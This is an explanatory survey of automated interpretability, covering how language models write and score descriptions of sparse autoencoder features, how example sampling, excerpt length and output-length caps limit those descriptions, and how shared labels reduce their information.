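# The practical limits of using language models to explain neural network features: length limits, partial coverage and expert checking

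## How a language model explains a network's features

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from the numbers the network computes while producing its output. They split those numbers into thousands or millions of components, called features. For each feature, they collect pieces of text on which it is active and ask a language model to describe in a sentence what the pieces have in common. They then use a language model again to test whether the sentence predicts when the feature is active. This produces a catalogue of short descriptions that people can search when they want to audit a model or change how it behaves.

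### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers. The list is 3,584 numbers long in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that researchers in this field often study. An activation is a unit's value for a given input. The unit is off when its activation is zero or close to zero.

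Most neurons, the individual units of a language model's network, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of text. This makes it hard to interpret the network by asking what activates each neuron. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly.

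A feature is one such direction, or one unit, that researchers treat as a candidate for carrying a single meaning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for looking inside the Gemma models, describes a feature more plainly as a detector that activates for a specific concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained their dictionary on text alone. A direction found this way may not match something the network really uses, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the directions "latents" and treats them as estimates of features.

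Researchers find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, and *f(x)* is the much longer list of feature activations. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b*. In the simplest version σ is the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder's weights is the direction of one feature, so the second equation rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation. If every direction has length one,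 training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing *x*. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two. McDougall's group and many others now use a variant called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. It penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

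Suppose a layer has two units and its dictionary has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with an offset of −0.5 for each feature, and the decoder's offset is zero. For a token with activations (3.0, 0.4), the encoder computes 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first feature, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for the second and −2.12 − 0.5 = −2.62 for the third. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only the first feature is on, at 2.5. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). This differs from the original activations by 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a squared error of 0.41. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.25.

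Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left nearly 12 million live features. Later training methods leave fewer dead features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in which only 7 percent were dead.

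Open dictionaries are mostly smaller, but they are released in large sets. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, with widths from about 16,000 to one million features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers. Even at the smaller width, these dictionaries have more than 1.3 million features in total. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that a single dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, which they consider too many to inspect manually.

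### Why researchers automated the work

The difficulty of inspecting so many units by hand first arose with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI argued that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and proposed using GPT-4 instead. They produced an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

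GPT-4 first received the excerpts on which a neuron was most active, as a long list with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short explanation. Then, acting as a simulator, it used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts not used to write it. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Accounts of the settings differ. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe a pool of 60,000 excerpts, each 64 tokens long, from which GPT-4 saw the top five. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe a pool of 50,000, from which it saw the top 20. Lee's group worked from OpenAI's published code, so their figures are probably more reliable.

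OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting.

Part of the problem was the use of single neurons, since a polysemantic neuron may have no description that is both short and correct. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised them for this score, but it still suggested looking beyond single neurons. SAEs find many directions at once, without optimising them for how well a language model can explain them.

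### From activations to a stored explanation

Current pipelines keep the outline of the 2023 method but replace most of its parts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open version that later work has adapted. This version explains SAE features instead of neurons and can run entirely on open models. The example that follows traces one feature from the paper through the pipeline.

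The pipeline first runs the subject model, the network under study, over ten million tokens of general text and records which features are on at each token and how strongly. Text that turns a feature on is called an activating example. One feature's activating examples include the phrases "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility".

The pipeline selects 40 activating examples for the feature from this record, each 32 tokens long. Researchers can take only the strongest examples or, as Paulo and colleagues recommend, sample across the whole range of activation strengths. The examples then go into a prompt. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's one-token-per-line layout used 2,338 tokens per prompt on average, while plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens used only 959. The shorter layout also improved the explanations GPT-3.5 wrote,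 but made no difference with GPT-4. The newer prompt therefore shows each example as running text, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their activations listed underneath.

Under its instructions, the language model must describe the pattern concisely, without listing possible interpretations, and put its answer on the last line after a fixed label. It also receives worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is that these are common idioms conveying positive sentiment.

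The explainer is the language model that reads a feature's activating examples and writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It described the feature above as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A program extracts this text from the reply and stores it under the feature's number in the dictionary, so other people can use it without repeating the process. Paulo's group released explanations for several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries through Neuronpedia, a public site that shows explanations beside activating examples. Kim and colleagues later took two of their three sets of explanations from the same site.

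### Testing the explanation

The stored explanation is still only a guess, so the pipeline's last step tests it on excerpts that the explainer has not seen. A language model called the scorer uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on these excerpts. In the example from Paulo and colleagues, the scorer reads the explanation and five excerpts. It should answer yes to "We needed to go back to" and to a mention of the term "regression", and no to a line about a baritone. Three scores based on this idea appear throughout the literature.

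The simulation score dates from 2023. The scorer estimates how active the feature is on every token of an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between those estimates and the true activations. A score of 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

For the detection score, the scorer reads whole excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and predicts whether each one does. It does not have to identify the token responsible. The score measures how well these predictions separate the two groups, and 0.5 is chance level.

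Fuzzing tests whether an explanation matches the specific tokens on which a feature is active. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked, either those on which the feature was active or a random selection, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

Excerpts on which the feature is off matter because an explanation can be too broad as well as too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, gave the example in 2024 of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" has high recall (the share of true cases it finds) but low precision (the share of predicted cases that are right), because the word also occurs in many other places. One that mentions "stop" after "don't" but omits "won't" has high precision and low recall. Simulation, as researchers usually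 ran it, favored recall, and it costs at least five times as much as the other two scores. Paulo and colleagues also argue that because features are sparse (off on nearly all text), predicting whether a feature is on captures most of what there is to predict about it.

Detection and fuzzing have since become common replacements for simulation. Kim and colleagues use both to score explanations from three explainers. They add an embedding score, which uses no scorer and instead measures how close an explanation and an excerpt are in a numerical representation of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two open models write explanations and test each other's. It reports detection results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. Simulation is still sometimes used. *Building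 Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes a simulation score for every feature and ignores those below a threshold, so that its detector relies only on features with a usable description.

| Pipeline | What it explains | What the explainer sees | Explainer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Top 5 excerpts of 64 tokens, by Lee's account | GPT-4 | Simulation |
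| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | SAE features of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 40 excerpts of 32 tokens | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Detection, fuzzing and others |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary | 20 excerpts from four bands of activation strength (Llama only) | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Detection, fuzzing, embedding |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | 100 high-impact and 100 random features per dictionary | Up to 30 excerpts of at most 33 tokens | Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B | Detection, each model scoring the other |

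### Where information drops out

Information is lost at four points between the recorded activations and the finished catalogue. First, the explainer's only information about a feature is forty excerpts of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 of the ten million tokens on which Paulo and colleagues recorded activations. Second, the explanations are short. EleutherAI measured an average of about 30 tokens per explanation, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* asks for one sentence and cuts the output off at 120 tokens. Third, researchers choose which features to explain, and choosing 200 leaves most of a dictionary without any description. Fourth, a language model judges each explanation on perhaps one or two hundred further excerpts, often without a person reading the explanation or the excerpts.

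## What evidence the explaining model sees

The explaining model can only describe what its examples show. Researchers decide how many examples to include, how strongly the feature should be active on them, and how much surrounding text to keep. Space in the prompt is limited, so longer excerpts leave room for fewer examples.

Recent studies have handled this trade-off differently. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, gave the explainer up to ten examples per feature, all from the top of the activation range. Each excerpt had up to 71 tokens, made up of the token on which the feature was most active, the 50 before it and the 20 after it. The features came from a relative of the SAE that models how fine-tuning changed a network, in this case a mathematics model fine-tuned on long reasoning transcripts. The explainer received at most 710 tokens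 per feature, little more than half as much text as the one Paulo and colleagues used, but each excerpt was more than twice as long.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They gave the explaining model 50 examples per feature. Half activated the feature, and the other half showed it what the feature did not respond to.

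In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use SAEs that encode the average activation over a stretch of text. No single token turns a feature on, so they stopped marking individual tokens for the explainer. It reads whole 128-token passages and is instructed to look for a shared topic, style or purpose, not a trigger word.

### Why the strongest examples give narrow explanations

Many pipelines use the strongest examples because these tend to have the clearest pattern, but they are a very small share of a feature's activations. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of tokens. A feature at exactly that rate would be active on 10,000 tokens in a sample of ten million, and its top 40 examples would be the strongest 0.4 percent of those. If the weaker activations fall on other kinds of text, the prompt contains none of that text, and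 the explanation can fit every example given while missing most of the feature's activity.

This worry is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text would suggest a simple concept, but its top sentences from another collection would suggest a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to common collections covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and recommended testing every explanation on several collections.

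Paulo and colleagues describe a feature from Gemma 2 9B. Given the examples that activated it most strongly, the explainer wrote that the feature stood for a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from the whole activation range, it wrote that the feature covered words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the name Buffy. The first explanation had a detection score of 0.74 and the second 0.93.

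They then compared sampling methods on more than 500 features. The scorer tested each explanation on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not. The table gives the median scores. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on all three measures.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
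| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Sampling examples across the range raised detection scores by only 0.02 and fuzzing scores by 0.03 to 0.04, while using the strongest examples gave better embedding scores. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. With the strongest examples, the middle half of detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

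The medians also hide large changes in individual features' scores, in both directions. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a description of food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range led the explainer to miss this obvious pattern and write a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. Overall, explanations from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive excerpts but missed more of the weakly activating ones. A pipeline could reasonably generate one explanation from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores higher, since detection takes little compute.

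Hu and colleagues tested explanations written from the strongest examples. The explanations had average detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84 on other strong excerpts, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on activating excerpts sampled uniformly. Including ordinary activations in the test therefore removed a third or more of the explanations' advantage over chance.

The radiology study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bouzid and colleagues found that examples from the top tenth of the activation range worked marginally better than examples spread across it. However, they also took the activating excerpts for scoring from the top fifth of the range, so their test left out the weaker activations, where a narrow explanation would be expected to fail. The result is better evidence about how to describe a feature's strong activations than about how to describe its full range.

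### How many examples are enough

Paulo and colleagues concluded that giving their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, more examples helps only up to a point. The median detection score was 0.71 with ten examples, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Fuzzing scores followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.73 to a peak of 0.76 with 40 examples. A stronger model might benefit from more examples.

The activation values listed under each example mattered even less. Removing them from the prompt lowered median detection from 0.74 to 0.73 and fuzzing from 0.76 to 0.75. The prompt already marks the active tokens, and the values add only how strongly the feature responded to them.

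The source of the text also made little difference to these scores. Paulo and colleagues measured median detection at 0.74 on one large web collection and 0.76 on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Features therefore seem about equally easy to explain in both collections, but this is only partly reassuring about the BERT illusion, because an explanation written from one collection could still fail on the other.

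### How much text surrounds the active token

In a language model that processes text from left to right, a feature's activation can depend on the current token and anything before it, so an excerpt that starts too late may leave out the cause. Paulo and colleagues found no significant change in scores when they varied the length of the excerpts, and they write that 32 tokens are enough to explain most features well. They expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages, and left these for later work because longer excerpts would require either fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

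The length of the text blocks fed to the subject model also affects how many features have any examples to show the explaining model. When Paulo and colleagues fed Gemma 2 9B text in blocks of 256 tokens, an average of 15 percent of the features in each layer's 131,000-feature dictionary were never active in ten million tokens. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5 percent were inactive. The choice of text also accounted for part of the gap. On the Pile, only 1 percent were inactive even with blocks of 256 tokens.

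Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give more direct evidence in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that short excerpts can omit the text that causes a feature to activate. They shortened activating examples to the active token and the ten tokens on either side, then ran the shortened text through the model again. Many features no longer activated. For those features, an explainer given only the 21 tokens would have to find a pattern in text that does not activate the feature by itself.

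Tian and colleagues kept only features that were still active on at least 90 percent of their shortened examples and had at least 15 examples in two million tokens. These two rules excluded an average of 35 percent of features in smaller dictionaries, 51 percent in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 79 percent in those with a million. The figures include features that were too rare, so they are upper limits on the share that shortening alone removed.

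Bouzid and colleagues showed the explaining model all the text up to the active token. They tried ending the excerpt 0, 10, 100 and 250 characters after the token, and 100 gave slightly better scores than the others.

Later text cannot have caused the activation, but it can help the explainer recognise what the token is part of. One of the worked examples in the prompt marks the token "IN" at the start of "INDICATION", a heading in radiology reports. If the excerpt stopped at the token, the explainer would have only two letters that could begin many words. Making the word recognisable probably accounts for some of the benefit of including later text, although a longer continuation could also distract the explainer from the relevant text. The improvement was small and comes from one kind of document, so 100 characters is a sensible starting point for similar work but not a general rule.

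The explainer in this study also lacked the X-ray. MAIRA-2 takes images as well as text, but Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o with text only, because earlier research had questioned how reliably similar models read chest X-rays. They replaced each image with a placeholder. To compensate, they tried adding the report's findings section, in which a radiologist describes what the image shows. To their surprise, this did not increase the number of features they could explain.

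They point out that MAIRA-2 is trained to write the findings section, and that they included that section's tokens when training and explaining the SAE. Many examples therefore already contained part of the description. The result provides little evidence about whether an explainer that can read X-rays would do better, and they name such a model as a possible improvement.

Wang and colleagues went furthest in widening what the explaining model sees, changing the features as well as the excerpts. They illustrate the reason with backtracking, when someone reasoning through a problem gives up one plan and tries another. An SAE that encodes single tokens can easily learn a feature for the word "wait" instead. Such a feature would miss the backtracking in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and activate on "Please wait by the entrance".

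To see whether averaging over passages changes this, they sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and gave a language model ten strongly activating passages for each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. In the dictionary trained to reconstruct passage averages, 34.8 percent of features were high-level, compared with 17.2 percent in a standard token-level dictionary. The model received only strongly activating passages, so the objection to top examples applies to these percentages too.

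### Similar texts that leave the feature off

An explainer given only activating examples, however many, does not see similar texts on which the feature was inactive. For example, a feature may respond to only some harmful requests. If all its examples are harmful requests, the natural explanation is still "harmful requests", and someone using the feature to monitor a model would miss the others.

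Tian and colleagues call the missing property sensitivity: how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They measure it without writing an explanation. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads 15 activating examples, ten of them the strongest, and writes ten new texts with the same properties. If the examples all mention watermelons, the new texts might include a sorbet recipe that uses one. The researchers then run the subject model on the new texts:

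$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{generated texts that activate the feature}}{\text{all generated texts}}$$

A feature that is active on four of the ten new texts has a sensitivity of 0.4.

They applied this to a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the rules on rarity and excerpt length, and most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they missed at least half of the texts they seemed to describe. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The rules favour common features that need little context, so the proportion could be higher in the whole dictionary.

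A feature can score well on one measure and badly on the other because the usual tests randomly select excerpts that don't activate the feature. Random text rarely mentions watermelons, so these tests seldom include an excerpt that mentions watermelons but doesn't activate the feature.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked human annotators, at least one of them an author, to compare texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79 percent of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating examples. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The sample is small, but the result makes poor imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

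Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant text because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra if the dictionary also has an algebra feature. The explanation "mathematics" would then be wrong for algebra, and nothing in the activating examples would reveal the error.

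In early trials for the same study, Tian and colleagues added an automatic description of the feature to the prompt that generated new texts, and the texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise, so the raw examples alone were a better guide.

In a stricter test of similarity, Wang and colleagues chose one feature from each dictionary to detect backtracking, then had a language model rewrite passages to keep the backtracking but remove its usual cue words. The feature from the passage-average dictionary detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while those from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5 percent. The test was especially hard for the token-level features because the rewriting deliberately removed words on which they had been active. Even so, it shows that "backtracking"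 would be a poor description of a feature that responds mostly to the words that usually accompany it.

### What a feature does to the output

Activating examples also don't show what happens after a feature turns on. Earlier layers determine when a feature is active, and later layers use its activation to help predict the next word. An explanation based on the examples describes only when the feature is active, although people often want to use features to change what a model writes.

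A feature's explanation can score well on detection but poorly predict what happens when the feature is amplified. In the radiology study, Bouzid and colleagues amplified each of 67 features while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. Most of the features had a detection F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.85. A language model judged whether the reports changed as the explanation implied. For the best feature, only 11.3 percent of reports changed as expected without other significant changes. Across all features, about 35 percent of reports did not change at all.

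One feature's explanation was that doctors are notified of findings immediately by telephone, and it predicted when the feature was active with an F1 of 0.86. In one report, amplifying the feature added mentions of a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung, but no telephone call. The amplification method may be part of the cause, but Bouzid and colleagues leave the question open. Whatever the cause, a good score for predicting activity did not mean that the explanation predicted the feature's effect.

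Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its ordinary explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. To explain such features, the researchers take ten prompts, each ending at the first token on which the feature is active, and add the feature's direction to the model's activations. The explainer receives each prompt with a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most. In a worked example, the probabilities of "4", "10" and "40" rise after "Given 4x is less than 10,", and the explanation is "numbers".

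To test an explanation *z*, they let the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once with the feature amplified and once without. A scorer then estimates how likely the explanation is after each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

If the scorer gives "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.01 after the ordinary text, that prompt contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself, which would be easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal intervention strengths.

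Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one, and their own explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. In the layer examined most closely, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, though the relationship was weak. Some features that look meaningless from their activating examples therefore have a clear effect on the output. Scores were low in early layers, where a feature's effect passes through many more steps before reaching the output. Output explanations will work for some of the features that ordinary explanations fail on, but probably not most.

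Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues developed this approach in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Besides amplifying a feature, they used a method that takes less computation and needs no example text. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each word, then gives the explainer the highest-scoring words. Descriptions based on outputs predicted a feature's effects better than descriptions based on activating examples. Combining the two gave the best predictions of both when a feature is active and what it does.

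Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort 7,000 features from the reasoning model by role, giving it up to ten of each feature's strongest examples and the words the feature promotes most. It classed about 48 percent as general language features, 37 percent as technical features for mathematics, science or code, and 8.6 percent as specific to reasoning. Some of the reasoning features activate in varied contexts but consistently promote words such as "Wait", a pattern that could easily be missed from the examples alone.

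They also traced which features lead the model to write these hesitation words by following the features' effects on one another and on the output. About 5,600 features, or 2.4 percent of the total, were responsible. Removing them cut the length of the model's answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Someone who had only a description of when those features are active could not have predicted that result.

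## How length limits cut explanations and what short ones lose

After reading its examples, the explainer has to describe the pattern in a few words. Researchers want short explanations because people have to read and search them, and because every extra token adds cost when a dictionary has thousands or millions of features. They limit the length with a token cap or with an instruction in the prompt to be brief. A token cap is set in the software that runs the explainer, and it stops the output at the limit, even in the middle of a sentence. The explainer can follow an instruction to be brief by using more compact wording or by leaving out details, but it may not follow the instruction at all.

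### Instructions and caps in practice

Some pipelines both cap the number of tokens and ask for a short explanation in the prompt. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines its 120-token cap with a request for one sentence. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, asked for one complete sentence of at most 15 words and set the cap at 40 tokens. Their explainer, a small open model called Mistral 7B, often went over the requested length, and its explanations averaged 23 words in a test on 2,240 features. When Zhang and Wang raised the request to 60 words and the cap to 160 tokens, the average was only 35.5 words. The requested length is therefore a poor guide to the actual length.

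English text usually has about four tokens for every three words, so a 23-word explanation uses about 31 of the 40 tokens allowed. An explanation a third longer would reach the limit. Code and markup have more tokens per word, so explanations that quote them have room for fewer words.

Explanations can waste some of their limited length on generic wording. One explanation in the study opens with "This feature in a sparse autoencoder detects patterns of" before it mentions commas that separate list items. Those nine words take up half the explanation and could begin the explanation of any feature. A prompt that asked for only the pattern would free that space without raising the length limit. Zhang and Wang's prompt also ruled out words such as "often" and "rarely", which makes it harder for the explainer to write that a pattern has exceptions.

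A model can also write a much shorter explanation than the length limit requires. In one transcript on Neuronpedia, a model was asked to explain a feature in 3 to 20 words. The feature's strongest examples are mostly Python code that loads a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The most active token is "name", probably from a variable called "model_name". The model first reasons that the feature seems to respond to a model's name, or a placeholder for it, in code that loads a tokenizer. Its final answer is "model name tokenizer loading", which no longer makes clear whether the feature is active on the name or on the tokenizer, although the limit allowed 16 more words.

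Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* explanation method forces the explainer to be concise. Of 20 recent explanations listed on its page, 15 are a single word or character, such as "office", "many" and "or". A one-word explanation can be complete if the feature responds to that word wherever it occurs. But a reader cannot tell from "office" whether the feature covers workplaces, political positions or both.

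### Reasoning that uses up the cap

Many recent explainers write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Neuronpedia transcript, the model writes about 2,400 characters of reasoning, or about 600 tokens at roughly four characters per token, before its four-word answer. Some software counts reasoning towards the cap, in which case a 120-token cap would stop this model while it was still describing its input, before it had suggested any pattern.

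When a length limit cuts off the output, what the pipeline stores depends on how it finds the answer. Paulo and colleagues' prompt requires the answer on the last line, after a fixed label. If the output stops during the reasoning, the pipeline finds no label and can report an error. If it stops partway through the last line, the pipeline stores whatever follows the label, which may be a fragment that looks like a complete sentence. A pipeline that treats the entire reply as the explanation would store the unfinished reasoning.

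The most reliable way to detect that an explanation was cut off is to record the stop reason. The software that runs a language model normally reports whether the output ended because the model produced its end marker or because it reached the length limit. If a catalogue lacks this record, researchers can look for a missing full stop or closing bracket, or for an unusual number of explanations exactly as long as the limit. Punctuation is weaker evidence because labels such as "office" never end with a full stop, and a cut can fall where the text already seems complete.

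Retrying a cut-off explanation helps only if the prompt or settings change. *Massive Activations* generates its explanations greedily, with the model always picking the most probable next token, so running the same prompt with the same cap would produce the same unfinished text. A pipeline could instead raise the cap, turn off the reasoning, or give the explainer its unfinished explanation and ask for a shorter version. It should also count how often explanations are cut off, since a high share suggests that the cap is too low for the whole dictionary.

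### What a missing ending can cost

A length cap cuts off the end of an explanation, which in English often contains the exceptions. In an invented example, a feature is active on 20 passages stating that a patient has heart failure and inactive on 20 stating that the patient does not. The explainer begins to write "heart failure, except where it is ruled out", but reaches the cap just before "except". The pipeline removes the trailing comma and stores "heart failure".

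| Explanation | Inactive passages in the test | Precision | Recall | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 that deny heart failure | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Cut | 20 that deny heart failure | 50% | 100% | 20 of 40 |
| Cut | 20 on unrelated subjects | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |

When the test includes the denials, a scorer using the cut explanation predicts that the feature is active on all 40 passages and is right about half of them. If unrelated passages replace the denials, the scorer makes no mistakes because none of those passages mentions heart failure, so the test gives no sign that the explanation is missing anything.

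*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight measures for comparing dictionaries, follows the usual practice of choosing inactive texts at random. If one random text in 1,000 denied that a patient had heart failure, a test with 100 random texts would include such a denial less than 10 percent of the time. When it did, the denial would change only one prediction in 200 if the test also had 100 activating texts.

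A different scoring formula does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues combine the share of active passages that an explanation matches, *r*⁺, with the share of inactive passages that it rejects, *r*⁻:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

This formula heavily penalizes broad explanations. An explanation that matches every inactive passage scores zero, however many active passages it also matches. The researchers use four active and four inactive passages for each feature. In the heart failure example, the cut explanation's score depends almost entirely on which inactive passages they include. It would score 1 if all four were unrelated, 0.86 if one was a denial and 0 if all four were denials.

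An explainer told to be brief could have kept the exception by writing "confirmed heart failure", which is shorter than the original, but only if its input had included some of the denials. An instruction to be brief at least allows this kind of rewording, whereas a cap removes the last words. A cap is still useful for stopping endless output, but it should be well above the length the prompt requests.

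### When many features share one explanation

A complete and accurate explanation can still be too short to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Several features share the same explanation, which is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature has several meanings.

McCann measures how far an explanation narrows down the choice of feature. Imagine that someone picks one of *N* features at random and reveals only its explanation. Identifying the feature takes log₂ *N* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. The explanation provides

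$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits. *F* is the feature, *A* is its explanation, and *n*ₐ is the number of features that have the explanation *a*. If four features have the explanations "cats", "cats", "dogs" and "birds", identifying one of them takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The explanations provide 2 − (2/4) × log₂ 2 = 1.5 bits on average. The missing half a bit is the uncertainty between the two "cats" features.

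McCann applied this to 722 features that an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had labelled by hand. The features come from Gemma 2 2B and from Pythia 70M, a much smaller open model. They have only 235 different labels, averaging about three words. About 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other, and the label "plural nouns" alone covers 101. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, of which the labels provide 6.65, or 70 percent. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

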